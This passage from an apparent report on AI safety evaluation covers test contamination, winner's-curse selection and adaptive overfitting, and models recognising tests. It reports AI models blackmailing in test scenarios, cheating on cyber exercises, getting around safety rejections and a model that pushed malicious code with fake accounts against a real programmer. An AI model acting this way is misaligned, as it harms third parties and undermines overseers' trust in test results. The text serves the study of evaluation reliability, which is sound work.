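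The improvement did not fully carry over to the next release. Less than three months later, OpenAI saw regressions in the jailbreak resistance of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol. It adjusted which high-risk requests the models refuse, but Mowshowitz (2026) reports in the blog post *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* that this only partly made up for the loss. He gives no figures for the size of the regression. A company that had stopped testing for jailbreaks after Astra's strong results would have missed the regression.

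Mowshowitz is less impressed by the stable alignment scores. He expects tests to become more misleading and alignment to become harder as models improve, so he takes similar scores to mean that OpenAI is losing ground. The scores alone don't support that conclusion. A flat score on an old test is some evidence that the tested behaviour has not become much worse, but it cannot show that safety has kept pace with the model's capabilities.

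### The GPT-4o update that passed its tests

In April 2025, OpenAI released a retrained version of GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, with a fault that none of the pre-release tests measured. The new version was sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI finished releasing it on Friday, 25 April, changed the system prompt late on Sunday to limit the damage, and began restoring the previous version on Monday.

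In *Expanding on What We Missed with Sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI says the update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial separately, including better use of memory and fresher data. The update also added a reward based on whether users clicked thumbs-up or thumbs-down. OpenAI initially assessed that the changes together had weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. It notes that user feedback can favour more agreeable answers.

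A programmer who combines several edits can also get an unexpected fault, but can often undo the edit that caused it. OpenAI could not simply remove the flattery from the finished weights, so it had to restore the whole earlier version and temporarily give up the update's other improvements.

Before the release, OpenAI ran its usual automated evaluations, and the results generally looked good. In a small trial, real users also seemed to like the new version. Some expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off, although they did not identify sycophancy as the problem. OpenAI had discussed the risk of sycophancy for some time, but none of the checks it used to decide on a release tested for it. It released the new version because of the positive results and later called that the wrong decision.

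This fault lay outside what the old tests covered, like the car-park program's mistake with Sunday prices, so it doesn't show that they had worn out. But a careful programmer would have known to test Sunday prices because the car park's owner had asked for them, whereas nobody at OpenAI had asked for a more flattering model. Retraining can create a fault in a behaviour that no one meant to change. This makes old tests more useful for the behaviours they cover, but it also means more can go wrong in the behaviours they don't cover.

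The expert testers, who could comment on anything, were the ones who noticed something wrong. Their impressions were vague and OpenAI had no corresponding score, so it went with the favourable numbers. OpenAI later said it would treat behavioural problems of this kind as a reason to block a release, even when the evidence was qualitative.

OpenAI also turned the discovery into a test it could repeat. The GPT-5 system card, published four months later, gives sycophancy scores of 0.145 for the latest GPT-4o and 0.052 for the fast version of GPT-5 (lower is better).

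## What happens when developers train or select on the tests?

When OpenAI turned sycophancy into a repeatable test, it also gained a score it could try to improve. Developers use safety tests this way all the time, and mostly they should, since a test has little value if nobody acts on the result. But once developers have used a test to shape a model, the model's score on that test is no longer a fair estimate of how it would do on new prompts.

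A test can influence a model in three ways. Test items, or close copies of them, can get into the training data, which is called contamination. The developer can train on new cases that resemble the items without copying any. The developer can also keep the test out of the training data but use its scores to choose among checkpoints, settings or training methods. This is called adaptive overfitting if those choices raise the test score more than they improve performance on new items.

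*How Much Do Large Language Model Cheat on Evaluation?* (2025) distinguishes contamination from "biased overtraining" on the tested tasks. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) draws much the same distinction between "benchleaking" and "benchmaxxing". The distinction matters because a developer can search the training data for copies of test items, but that search will miss examples that reword a test item but keep its structure.

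### Test items in the training data

The clearest sign of contamination is a model that writes out test items that were not in its prompt. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* describes a search for this in four public base models, which have had only pretraining. The researchers gave each model some solved examples and one test question, and let it keep writing after it answered. They counted a further item as leaked only if the model reproduced the whole question, any answer options and the reference answer.

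ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base, from the Chinese company Baidu, reproduced 96.3% of the programming problems in HumanEval and 85.4% of the questions in OpenBookQA, a multiple-choice test. It sometimes continued through a test in the original order, and it copied a typo from one problem. DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Base reproduced 9.1% of HumanEval and none of OpenBookQA.

The researchers then rescored the models and marked every leaked item wrong. ERNIE's average over 20 benchmarks fell from 85.17 to 68.55, which moved it from first to last of the four. DeepSeek's fell by only 1.5 points. This correction can understate a model's ability, because the model may be able to solve an item it has memorised. ERNIE's HumanEval score dropped from 100 to 3.66, and its real programming ability is surely better than that. The correction can also miss leaks, because a model that recites nothing may still have trained on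 the items.

The same paper reports signs of leaked grading rules in a finished assistant, Kimi K3.1 Pro. One task asked for a four-part harmony in the style of Bach without specifying vocal ranges. When the researchers asked for its instructions, the model listed all four ranges that the hidden grading program checked. A model could guess some such rules from general knowledge, but K3.1 Pro stated apparent hidden rules on 9 of 63 tasks while solving them normally, compared with only one for the earlier Kimi K3.

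All of these are tests of ability, and contamination may work differently in a safety benchmark. Exam questions often appear online with their answers, but published lists of harmful requests often don't include replies, so reading such a list in pretraining does not teach a model to refuse. The score would rise more directly if the developer later trained the model on the same requests with approved replies. Leaked documents about a test might also help a model recognise it.

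In *EvalSafetyGap*, a survey of 373 studies, Ulurmak and Kurban (2026) treat contaminated benchmarks and over-optimised safety scores as related measurement problems. In both, a score can improve while the quality it is meant to measure remains uncertain. They do not claim that all such failures have one cause. Evidence from mathematics or programming tests doesn't necessarily apply to refusals.

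### Choosing the best of 20 checkpoints

A developer can get a misleading score without training on any test items. Suppose a training run produces 20 checkpoints that each fail 2% of prompts of a certain kind. The developer tests them all on the same 200 prompts and releases the one with the fewest failures.

Each checkpoint should fail about four prompts, but some will be lucky. If the results are independent, the probability that a given checkpoint fails at most one prompt is:

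0.98²⁰⁰ + 200 × 0.02 × 0.98¹⁹⁹ ≈ 0.089

The probability that at least one of the 20 does this well is:

1 − (1 − 0.089)²⁰ ≈ 0.85

So the developer has about an 85% chance of reporting a failure rate of 0.5% or less for a model that really fails 2% of the time. There is even a 30% chance that the winner will have a perfect score. The more checkpoints the developer tries, the worse this gets:

| Checkpoints tested | Chance that the best one fails at most 1 of 200 prompts |
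|---|---|
| 1 | 9% |
| 5 | 37% |
| 20 | 85% |
| 50 | 99% |

Statisticians call this the winner's curse. It is related to the regression to the mean that made successor models look better than they were on OpenAI's Production Benchmarks, although that effect came from selecting prompts rather than models. If the developer tested the winning checkpoint on 200 new prompts, the expected number of failures would be about four.

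Real checkpoints are not independent, because they come from the same training run and will fail many of the same prompts. Luck therefore has less effect on the result when a developer picks the best one. If all 20 fail exactly the same prompts, testing 20 is no different from testing one, and the 85% falls back to 9%. *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* gives a proof that similarity between models limits overfitting. It also reports that models built for ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs, agree much more than their accuracy alone would imply.

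Real checkpoints also differ in quality, so choosing the one with the best test score does some good. Suppose ten checkpoints fail 1% of prompts and ten others fail 3%. The one with the best score on 200 prompts has about a 98% chance of being one of the safer ten. Its score will still overstate its safety, because it will almost always fail one prompt or none, while a 1% failure rate means two failures on average.

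A simple remedy is to choose a checkpoint using one set of prompts and report its failure rate on another. A larger test also helps. With 2,000 prompts instead of 200, the best of 20 equally safe checkpoints would typically show a failure rate of about 1.4%, much closer to the true 2%. *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation* (2026) proposes a correction called SIREN for developers who reuse benchmark items to tune a prompt or another part of a system. It repeatedly splits the items and accounts for the selection when estimating the final score.

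### The theory of reused test sets

If a developer fixes all the models before looking at any results, testing many of them does limited damage. Let *k* be the number of models and *n* the number of test items, drawn at random. Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, give the standard bound on the probability that any model's measured failure rate is wrong by more than ε:

2k · e^(−2ε²n)

With 1,000 prompts and 95% confidence, this bound allows an error of 4.3 percentage points for one model, 5.8 points for 20 models and 9.4 points for a million. It covers every model at once, so it also covers whichever one the developer picks afterwards. The bound is loose for models that rarely fail, but the error it allows grows slowly with the number of models.

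The bound no longer applies when earlier scores influence later models. A developer who sees a change raise the score will keep that change and try another, so the later models depend on which prompts happen to be in the test.

In *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015) showed how much selecting on a test set can inflate scores. They generated 10,000 records for training and 10,000 for testing. Each record had 10,000 random attributes and a label chosen by a simulated coin flip, so no method could predict labels with more than 50% accuracy. A simulated analyst looked for attributes that seemed related to the label in the training set, kept only those that showed the same relation in the test set, and combined 500 of them into a prediction rule. The rule scored over 63% on the test set but did no better than guessing on new records.

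Dwork and colleagues proposed a program called Thresholdout that stands between the analyst and the test set. For each question, it compares the result on the training data with the result on the test data. If the two are close, it returns the training result, and the analyst learns almost nothing about the test set. If they are far apart, it returns the test result with random noise added and uses one unit of a budget *B*. When the budget is gone, it stops answering.

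To answer *m* questions within an error τ, with a probability of at most β that any answer is further off, the number of test items must be at least of the order of:

(ln(m/β) / τ²) × min{ B, √(B · ln(ln(m/β)/τ)) }

The test set size needed for reliable answers grows only with the logarithm of the number of questions, so an analyst can ask an enormous number of them as long as few expose overfitting. A test set wears out by revealing information, so the number of runs alone is a poor guide to how worn it is. Beizer suspected this when he blamed the feedback to programmers.

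Blum and Hardt designed a simpler method, the Ladder, for competitions that score submitted models on a public leaderboard. The Ladder publishes a new score only if it beats the previous best by a set margin. Otherwise it repeats the old best score, so a competitor cannot learn from small, lucky improvements.

They found that, in the worst case, the error of an ordinary leaderboard grows in proportion to √k, so four times as many submissions can double it. The Ladder's error is at most of the order of (log k / n)^(1/3), and no method can do better than the order of (log k / n)^(1/2). The Ladder can keep its error this low because it tracks only the best model so far. Under a standard assumption from cryptography, no efficient method can give accurate scores for every model when many more than n² models are chosen adaptively.

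These guarantees require large test sets. With 1,000 submissions and a margin of ten percentage points, Blum and Hardt's formula requires more than 26,000 items to give 95% confidence that the best score is within 15 points of its true value. Such a guarantee is useless for a safety set of 1,000 prompts with scores near 99%. The idea of limiting feedback still applies, because a developer who sees only whether a new model is clearly better has less to overfit to than one who reads a list of failures after every run.

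### New versions of old tests

The theory describes the worst case, and for several years the evidence from ordinary research was more reassuring. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) built new test sets for ImageNet and for CIFAR-10, a set of much smaller images. Researchers had tuned their models on the original sets for almost ten years. The team collected new images from the same sources and followed the original labelling instructions.

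Every model did worse on the new images. Accuracy fell by 11 to 14 percentage points on ImageNet and by 3 to 15 on CIFAR-10. Adaptive overfitting can cause drops like these, but it should have hurt later models most, because they had benefited from more years of tuning on the old test. Instead, later models tended to lose less, and the ranking of the models hardly changed. Each additional point of accuracy on the old test set went with about 1.1 points on the new one for ImageNet and 1.7 for CIFAR-10.

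Recht and colleagues concluded that the new images were slightly harder. When they kept only the easiest candidate images, the models nearly regained their original scores. Results from over one hundred competitions on Kaggle, a company that hosts machine learning contests, were also reassuring. *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* compared the public rankings, which competitors could check repeatedly, with final rankings from data used only once, and found little evidence of substantial overfitting.

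Researchers have proposed several explanations besides the similarity of models. Blum and Hardt suggested that people who respond mainly to convincing improvements behave as if they were using the Ladder. *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit* (2026) reviews other work, including a finding that a test with many possible labels is harder to exploit because learning that one answer is wrong still leaves many alternatives. A refusal test largely lacks that protection, because the developer already knows which behaviour is scored as correct.

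The old ImageNet test still showed researchers which designs were better, but it understated how often models would fail on new images. The best ImageNet model in the study had an error rate of about 17% on the old test and 28% on the new one. A safety team relying on the old test to estimate a model's failure rate would have been badly misled, even without any adaptive overfitting.

Contamination became a more serious concern again with language models, because their training data include much of the internet. Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024), in *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*, commissioned 1,205 new problems to match GSM8k, a popular arithmetic test. People wrote the problems without help from language models, and the team kept them private. To check that the new problems resembled the originals, annotators tried to pick the new one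 out of groups of five. They succeeded 21.8% of the time, compared with the 20% expected from guessing.

Some models scored up to 8 percentage points lower on the new problems than on the old ones. Nearly all versions of the Phi and Mistral models did better on the old test, but the leading models of the time showed little sign of overfitting. Models that assigned a higher probability to the exact text of the old problems also tended to show larger drops, which suggests partial memorisation. Phi-2's score fell by 6 points, but it still solved more than half of the new problems, so contamination explained only part of its score on the old test.

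Zhang and colleagues thought it more likely that stronger models had learned to solve the problems, whether or not they had seen them, than that the leading developers had been more careful with their data. They based this on Mistral's largest model being the only one in its family without signs of overfitting. More recent results show that contamination persisted as models improved. ERNIE reproduced 80.1% of GSM8k, and its score on the benchmark fell from 91.21 to 17.21 when the researchers gave no credit for the items it had reproduced.

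### Many scores instead of one

The reassuring studies mostly concern tests with one main score, but a system card reports many. Allouah and Duchi (2026) proved in *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?* that reporting multiple scores can make a test much easier to overfit. With one score, a developer learns something only when a model sets a new record. When violence, self-harm and fraud are scored separately, a model can set a record under one weighting of the scores but not under another, so the results can guide the developer's next choice much more often.

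They show that the number of test items needed to track the best of *k* models accurately depends on the number of criteria. If the number of criteria is fixed, the number of items needed grows in proportion to log *k*. If the number of criteria itself grows like log *k*, the number of items needed grows like √*k* in the worst case. Going from 100 models to 10,000 doubles log *k* but multiplies √*k* by ten.

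Allouah and Duchi also simulated a strategy that deliberately exploited feedback from four language-model benchmarks with five to ten criteria. When the feedback included only new records in the total score, the strategy produced a false winner (a system that came first on the reused items but not on held-out ones) in 48.5% of trials on average. When the feedback also included scores on each task for systems that offered some new trade-off, the figure was 95.2%.

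Most of these simulations allowed 32,768 submissions, far more than the checkpoints a safety team is likely to compare, and developers are not normally trying to fool their own tests. Allouah and Duchi leave open how often ordinary development causes this problem. But their proof removes one reason for confidence, because a developer who works on whichever safety category looks weakest is using this richer kind of feedback. *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set* (2026) describes choosing training settings by test score as common practice and examines whether benchmark rankings hold up when developers do this, so the question is still unsettled for ordinary work too.

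### What Anthropic learned from training on its blackmail test

The best evidence about safety tests comes from Anthropic's attempts to stop its models from blackmailing people in fictional scenarios. The full report, by Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, describes experiments on Claude Sonnet 4 with three tests, which gave the model an opportunity to blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime. The model took the harmful option 22% of the time, averaged over the three tests.

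The researchers first generated tens of thousands of scenarios with the same structure as the tests and trained the model on about 10,000 examples in which an assistant had behaved well. Despite the close match, the rate fell only to 15%. They then produced better examples by telling the assistant to consider its ethical obligations, and removed that instruction before training. The new examples showed the assistant's reasons as well as its decision.

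A different dataset contained no scenario in which an AI faced a temptation. Instead, a user who could reach a reasonable goal by breaking a rule or avoiding oversight asked for advice, and the assistant gave a thoughtful answer. Training data come in tokens, which are words or pieces of words:

| Training | Tokens | Harmful choices on the three tests |
|---|---|---|
| No additional training | none | 22% |
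| Cases like the tests, good behaviour only | about 30 million | 15% |
| Cases like the tests, with ethical reasoning | about 30 million | 3% |
| More of the same | about 85 million | about 1% |
| Advice to users facing a dilemma | 3 million | about 1% |

The last two methods did equally well on these tests, but only the advice also improved results on Anthropic's broader alignment assessment. The cases resembling the tests did not help there, even in the larger amount, so Anthropic could have removed nearly all the failures its tests could detect without fixing the broader problem.

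Training on material even less like the tests also helped. In a separate experiment, training on documents about Claude's principles, together with stories about AI systems behaving well, cut a model's blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, though the stories were not about blackmail. These gains persisted when the team continued training with reinforcement learning.

The quality of the training examples mattered, as well as how much they differed from the test. In the advice dataset, Claude rewrote each answer to fit Anthropic's principles more closely. Without that step, the rate was 19%, hardly better than with no additional training.

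These results also involve some selection, because the team compared many datasets on the same three tests. The best dataset therefore probably looks a little better than it is, an effect known as the winner's curse. Such luck is unlikely to explain a drop from 22% to 1%, especially since results also improved on the separate assessment. The experiments used small and medium-sized Claude models, and Anthropic says it has no systematic evidence on how the methods work at other scales.

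The same score can mean different things depending on how a model was trained. Anthropic reports that every Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has had a perfect score on the blackmail test, where Opus 4 had blackmailed up to 96% of the time. But among released models, only Haiku 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5 had trained on cases like the test. Sonnet 4.5's blackmail rate was close to zero, so the test couldn't distinguish it from Opus 4.5 and later models, but it misbehaved much more often than they did in situations far from its training.

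Anthropic considers it sensible to train directly on a test for a narrow fault, such as weakness to one known jailbreak, because the test then covers most of what the developer wants to fix. The blackmail scenarios, however, were meant to sample a much broader failure, and training on near-copies of them made them a worse sample.

### Does testing every checkpoint guarantee a pass?

Anthropic's 2025 report on its Claude 4 models provoked a public argument about selection. The company had run the same tests on many checkpoints and used the results to guide further training. One critic argued that this amounts to continuing until a checkpoint passes enough of the tests, then releasing it. Under such a rule, any released model will have passed enough of the tests, so passing is weak evidence that the model is safe.

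The critic described several kinds of model that would pass the tests. One might have learned to behave well only in the tested cases. Another might be the first checkpoint to pass by luck, with the same faults as the other checkpoints on similar tests that nobody ran. A third might be deceptive and behave well because it recognised the tests. A report about any of them could look much like a report about a safe model.

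People who had worked on the alignment assessment replied that they kept changing their methods and looking for new ways to draw out bad behaviour, rather than repeating a fixed set of tests until everything passed. They said they had not trained very hard against the assessment, and that if one test had strongly influenced training, they gave more weight to others. They had also examined early checkpoints and older models, so they thought a deceptive model would probably have slipped up at some point.

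One of them conceded that searching until the best available methods find nothing raises the same problem at a higher level. Another acknowledged that training and testing had not been completely separate, and that the team had not held back any test until the end. They also said that the assessment was never meant to prove the model safe, and that the case for release depended mainly on the model's limited ability to cause a catastrophe.

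Training on a test comes much closer to guaranteeing a good score than selecting on it does. Suppose a developer has 20 independent checkpoints that each fail 5% of prompts, and picks the one that scores best on a 1,000-prompt test, without further training. That checkpoint will typically still fail about 37 prompts, and no realistic number of checkpoints would produce a perfect score by luck. Selection alone can't keep a common fault from showing up on a large test, but training in response to the failures can, as Anthropic's results with near-copies of its own tests show.

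One of the replies also accepted that the critic's description was accurate for ordinary behaviours such as refusing harmful requests. This concession matters little for the Claude 4 assessment, which was mainly about deception and hidden goals, but it matters more for fixed safety benchmarks, because many of them measure such refusals.

A pass after repeated attempts can still be informative if the developer reports how it came about. A first checkpoint that passes every test is better evidence than a fortieth that passes after 39 rounds of correction. The critic suggested running some tests much less often, and ideally only once, after training is finished.

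### Attackers and tests kept out of training

For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI gave half of each fixed jailbreak set to an attacker model that had produced no training data, and it wrote some tests after training had finished. It added details about which tests these were to the system card six days after publishing it. Without those details, outsiders could not have told which results came from tests that had no chance to influence Astra.

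The two halves of the jailbreak set are most useful reported separately. Suppose a model resists 99.9% of prompts from the familiar attacker and 95% from the held-out one. The overall score of about 97.5% looks fine, but the model fails 50 times as often against the held-out attacker. Even a held-out attacker may use some of the same tactics as the attackers used in training, particularly if the same company built them all.

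Two of the tests that OpenAI wrote after training measure how a model responds when its work is blocked. In one, another model has just rejected an action as unsafe. At the highest reasoning setting, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to get around the rejection in 5% of runs, mostly by repeating a similar command, and Astra never did. In the other, the obstacle is a warning or an access restriction in the working environment. Sol looked for a way around it in 64% of runs and Astra in 19%.

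OpenAI could not have trained Astra on these tests or used their scores to choose among training methods for it, so the results are better evidence of general improvement than a higher score on an old set would be. But the tests aren't independent of OpenAI's priorities, because the company knew what it had trained Astra to do. If it designed them around mistakes it had seen in Sol, they would favour Astra for the same reason that the Production Benchmarks favour newer models.

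A third test gave models extremely difficult cybersecurity exercises and an opportunity to cheat. OpenAI developed it after a security incident involving the AI company Hugging Face. OpenAI says it did not build training tasks to target this test but did penalise cheating and unauthorised actions in other tasks, so the test measures whether the effects of that training carried over. Sol made a substantial attempt to cheat 55.4% of the time, and Astra never did.

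OpenAI cautions that the absence of observed failures on a test like this does not mean Astra would respect every limit elsewhere. Its broader tests support this warning. In simulated workplace tasks without additional instructions about when to ask for confirmation, Astra caused a harmful or unauthorised outcome 3.4% of the time, compared with 18.8% for Sol.

OpenAI and Gray Swan, an outside company that tests AI systems against attacks, both measured Astra's resistance to prompt injection, which uses hidden instructions. Astra scored 99.79% on OpenAI's internal test, which comes from the same GPT-Red programme as the automated attacker that Astra trained against. Gray Swan used 1,810 attacks selected from its own competitions. It estimated that an attacker given 15 attempts would succeed at least once in 8.5% of scenarios with Astra, compared with 27.0% with Sol.

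OpenAI's result is an average over single queries, while Gray Swan's allows the attacker 15 attempts. If those attempts were independent and equally likely to succeed, Gray Swan's figures would correspond to success rates of about 2.1% per attempt for Sol and 0.6% for Astra. By this rough conversion, failures became 3.5 times rarer on the external test. On OpenAI's internal test, they became 18 times rarer, falling from 3.77% to 0.21%.

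Astra may have become especially good at resisting the style of attack it trained against, which would explain the gap. The gap could also have other causes, since Gray Swan used different attacks and tested a version of Astra with safeguards enabled. The conversion is also uncertain. If some scenarios are much easier to attack than others, the true success rates per attempt are higher than 2.1% and 0.6%. Both tests found a large improvement, but a customer who relied only on the internal test would probably have expected too much.

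## Do models recognise tests they have met before?

By 2015, Volkswagen had sold about 11 million diesel cars with software that could recognise an emissions test. Regulators ran the test in a laboratory, where the car's wheels turned on rollers and a driver followed a published schedule of speeds. The European schedule lasted 1,180 seconds, covered about 11 kilometres and was the same for every car. According to the US Environmental Protection Agency, the software checked the steering wheel's position, the speed, how long the engine had been running and the air pressure. If these matched the official test, the emission controls worked fully. On the road, the software turned them down, and the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides.

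Researchers at West Virginia University found the discrepancy in Volkswagen's emissions by driving cars on ordinary roads with measuring equipment on board. Repeating the laboratory test would never have revealed it. The fixed schedule made the test easy to detect, since a car whose wheels turn for twenty minutes while nobody steers is almost certainly on rollers. But people at Volkswagen wrote the detection code on purpose, and investigators could eventually find it. A language model could come to recognise tests without anyone intending it, and investigators would have no equivalent line of code to look for.

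### How a model could learn to recognise tests

Researchers publish their test scenarios so that others can repeat them, and journalists and bloggers then discuss the results. Anthropic's blackmail scenario got a lot of coverage in 2025. A model trained on later text may have read what the scenario was, what earlier models did and what the researchers hoped to see. It could learn all this from commentary that doesn't reproduce any test items, so a search for contamination might find nothing.

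A model could also learn what tests generally look like. In many test scenarios, an AI agent gets a firm goal and a few emails, one of which reveals a secret, whereas real inboxes contain mostly newsletters and rescheduled meetings. Developers also train models on simulated tasks graded by a program, and a model that works out how the program grades will tend to score higher. Such training can reward attention to signs of grading, even if nobody intended it.

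Unrealistic details can also reveal a test, and more capable models can actively look for them. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, quote the private reasoning of several models during simulated hacking exercises at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body. Claude Opus 5 considered cryptographically verifying a website's security certificate, because a simulator that invents the site's replies might get the mathematics wrong.

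Models also mistake ordinary situations for tests. Mythos 5 sometimes cited the date, 2026, as a sign that its surroundings were artificial, although Anthropic deployed it in June 2026. It also treated a programmer's instruction file for an AI coding assistant as bait, though many real programmers keep one.

### Knowing a test, suspecting one and acting on it

A model that recognises a particular test might name the paper it comes from or predict how the scenario ends. A model can also detect that it is being tested without having seen the test before. Neither means that it will behave differently. For example, a model might correctly identify the blackmail scenario and still act as it would have otherwise.

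*‘I think you’re testing me’* (Nolan, 2025) reports an early public example of a model saying it suspected a test. Claude Sonnet 4.5 told safety researchers that it would prefer everyone to be honest about what was happening. The remark doesn't show that the model had seen the test before, or that it would have answered differently in ordinary use.

OpenAI makes a similar distinction for GPT-6 Astra. It calls written reasoning about how a model will be graded, rewarded or monitored "verbalized metagaming". It uses the term "oversight gaming" only when the model also acts on that reasoning in a way that undermines what the test result is supposed to show.

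The effect on behaviour also depends on what kind of test the model thinks it is in:

| What the model concludes | Plausible effect on its behaviour |
|---|---|
| Somebody is checking whether it behaves well | fewer harmful actions than in ordinary use |
| The people and websites around it are simulated | more harmful actions, since they would hurt nobody |
| Somebody is measuring its skill | more effort to complete the task, perhaps by forbidden means |

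A single rate of "evaluation awareness" can therefore combine suspicions that push a safety score in opposite directions.

### How researchers measure evaluation awareness

The most common way to check whether a model recognises a test is to read the reasoning it writes before it acts and count how often that reasoning mentions a test. Another language model usually does the counting. The result depends on whether the count includes passing suspicions of being tested or only firm statements, and the method misses any model that recognises a test but doesn't mention it in its written reasoning.

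That omission matters more for some models than for others. OpenAI found that Astra has more control over its written reasoning than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and is less likely to put incriminating information there. If a later model mentions tests less often, it may suspect them less often, or it may just leave more of its suspicions out of its written reasoning.

Researchers can instead ask the model afterwards what it thinks the task was for. Järviniemi and colleagues did both in their simulated exercises. Mythos 5 raised the possibility of an alignment test, meaning a test of whether it behaves as intended, in only 2% of its runs, but it identified that purpose in 45% when they asked it an open-ended question afterwards. The two figures alone don't show whether the model had noticed far more than it wrote or the question made it think about something it had not considered while working.

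The wording of a question can also affect whether a model's answers appear to match its actions. In a related experiment, most of the models attacked a programmer's project in circumstances where they said, when asked, that doing so would harm a real person. When the researchers asked only whether the programmer was real, just three models showed a clear mismatch between what they said and what they did.

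A third method asks a model to sort transcripts from tests and real use, so researchers can count how often it mistakes real use for a test. Suppose a model labels 70% of test transcripts as tests, but also 30% of real ones. It can tell them apart to some degree, but if it behaved well only when it suspected a test, it would also behave well in 30% of real conversations. Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) report in *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* that models could not reliably distinguish their simulated coding work from real deployment data. However, a model might be good at sorting finished transcripts but bad at noticing a test while doing the work, or the reverse.

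Finally, researchers can find a pattern of activity inside the network that is stronger during tests than during ordinary use, suppress it while the model works, and see whether behaviour changes. Anthropic did this with Claude Opus 4.5 in 2025, while also monitoring what the model wrote about being tested. Of the four methods, only this one directly examines whether awareness of being tested affects behaviour. However, the same pattern might also represent fiction or danger, so suppressing it could change behaviour for another reason, and could leave other traces of awareness in place. The method also requires access to the model's internal activity, which outside testers seldom have for leading commercial models.

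Judging by the available figures, recent models often suspect that they are being tested. Forkast, a news site, reports that the testing organisation Apollo Research found evaluation awareness in 41.1% of Astra's samples at high reasoning effort. In November 2026, OpenAI found more signs of it in GPT-6.2 Astra than in GPT-6 Astra. Mowshowitz concludes that, unless OpenAI changes course, people should assume that future Astra models always know when they are being tested. That is a sensible precaution for testers, but it goes beyond the measurements, which cannot show how often a model notices a test without mentioning it.

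Simulation awareness also occurs during real work. Järviniemi and colleagues cite an OpenAI figure of 0.76% for the company's internal use of its models. So a model's statement that its surroundings are simulated is poor evidence that they are.

### The UK institute's replay of an attack

In July 2026, AISI gave Mythos 5 a hacking exercise in which it had to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. The institute had left internet access on and the model's cybersecurity safeguards off. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in nine of 43 runs the model went beyond the exercise and took actions that affected real people and organisations.

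In the worst run, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real programmer's public project and created fake accounts to press the programmer to accept it. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) reports that no real-world harm resulted. The model had referred to the people it was targeting as "personas". The task was openly presented as an exercise, so the model was right to think it was in one, but it mistook real people for part of it.

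Järviniemi and colleagues then reran the episode from just before Mythos 5 submitted the malicious code. On long tasks, a model works from a summary of what it has done so far. They took Mythos 5's summary from that point, removed misleading words such as "persona", and added up to 16 pieces of information indicating that the programmer was a real person with no connection to the exercise. They let the model continue for up to 50 turns while a simulator generated the replies from websites, so nothing reached the real internet.

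The added information did not lower Mythos 5's attack rate. Even with all 16 additions, it continued the attack in every sample, counting preparation as an attack. Yet when the researchers stopped and questioned it, about four additions were enough for it to say, more than half the time, that the attack would harm a real person and was outside the exercise. When the researchers also added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", the model attacked in only 3 of 25 samples.

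If Mythos 5 had attacked because it believed the programmer was simulated, strong evidence against that belief should have made it attack less. Järviniemi and colleagues think the model was doing something like motivated reasoning, in which the wish to finish the task shapes the conclusion. They catalogued 15 kinds of invalid argument that models gave about the programmer, all supporting the conclusion that the programmer was simulated.

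Mythos 5 became more likely to say the programmer was simulated as it worked, so its answer at the start may not describe what guided it later. The replay also differed from July in that the programmer's replies really were simulated, so a model that noticed this would have been correct. The researchers left Astra out of their main replay results because it suspected simulation too often for them to trust the comparison.

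Most other models in the main replay also frequently attacked in circumstances where they said, when asked, that attacking would harm a real person. The exception, Claude Opus 5.5, never attacked. It also raised the possibility of an alignment test in its written reasoning more often than earlier Claude models did, and Järviniemi and colleagues think this may explain part of the improvement.

### Why a lower attack rate is hard to read

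To find out how common such attacks are, the same team built 100 new simulated scenarios and ran eight models on them. The table shows the share of runs in which each model tried to deliver malicious code to someone outside the exercise, and the main reason the models gave in their reasoning for not trying.

| Model | Runs | Tried to deliver malicious code | Main reason for not doing so |
|---|---|---|---|
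| Claude Opus 4.8 | 200 | 8% | practical obstacles |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 500 | 60% | practical obstacles |
| Claude Opus 5 | 500 | 1% | harmful or outside the task |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 300 | 0.3% | harmful or outside the task |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 300 | 0% | harmful or outside the task |
| GPT-5.5 | 500 | 0% | practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 500 | 7% | harmful or outside the task |
| GPT-6 Astra | 300 | 32% | harmful or outside the task |

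A score of zero can mean different things. Neither GPT-5.5 nor Opus 5.5 ever tried to deliver the code, but GPT-5.5 mostly gave up because of obstacles, such as a website that would not let it open an account, so it might score above zero in an easier setting. The 8% for Opus 4.8 may also be too low, because the model ran out of space for its long reasoning in 153 of its 200 runs.

Among the Claude models, the rate fell from 60% to almost nothing, but the newer models also suspected an alignment test much more often than Mythos 5 did. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree over whether better training or awareness of the test explains the drop. Järviniemi and colleagues say only that they cannot confidently attribute it to better alignment.

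Some arithmetic helps to show how much awareness would have to explain. Let *a* be the share of runs in which a model recognises the test, *u* its attack rate when it doesn't, and *v* its attack rate when it does. The rate that researchers observe is:

observed rate = (1 − a)u + av

Suppose Mythos 5.1 attacks as often as Mythos 5 when it fails to recognise a test, so *u* is still 60%, and never attacks when it does recognise one, so *v* is zero. It would then have to recognise the test in more than 99% of runs to produce an observed rate of 0.3%. If it recognised the test in only half of the runs, and still never attacked in those, its attack rate in the other half would be about 0.7%, and nearly all of the improvement would be real.

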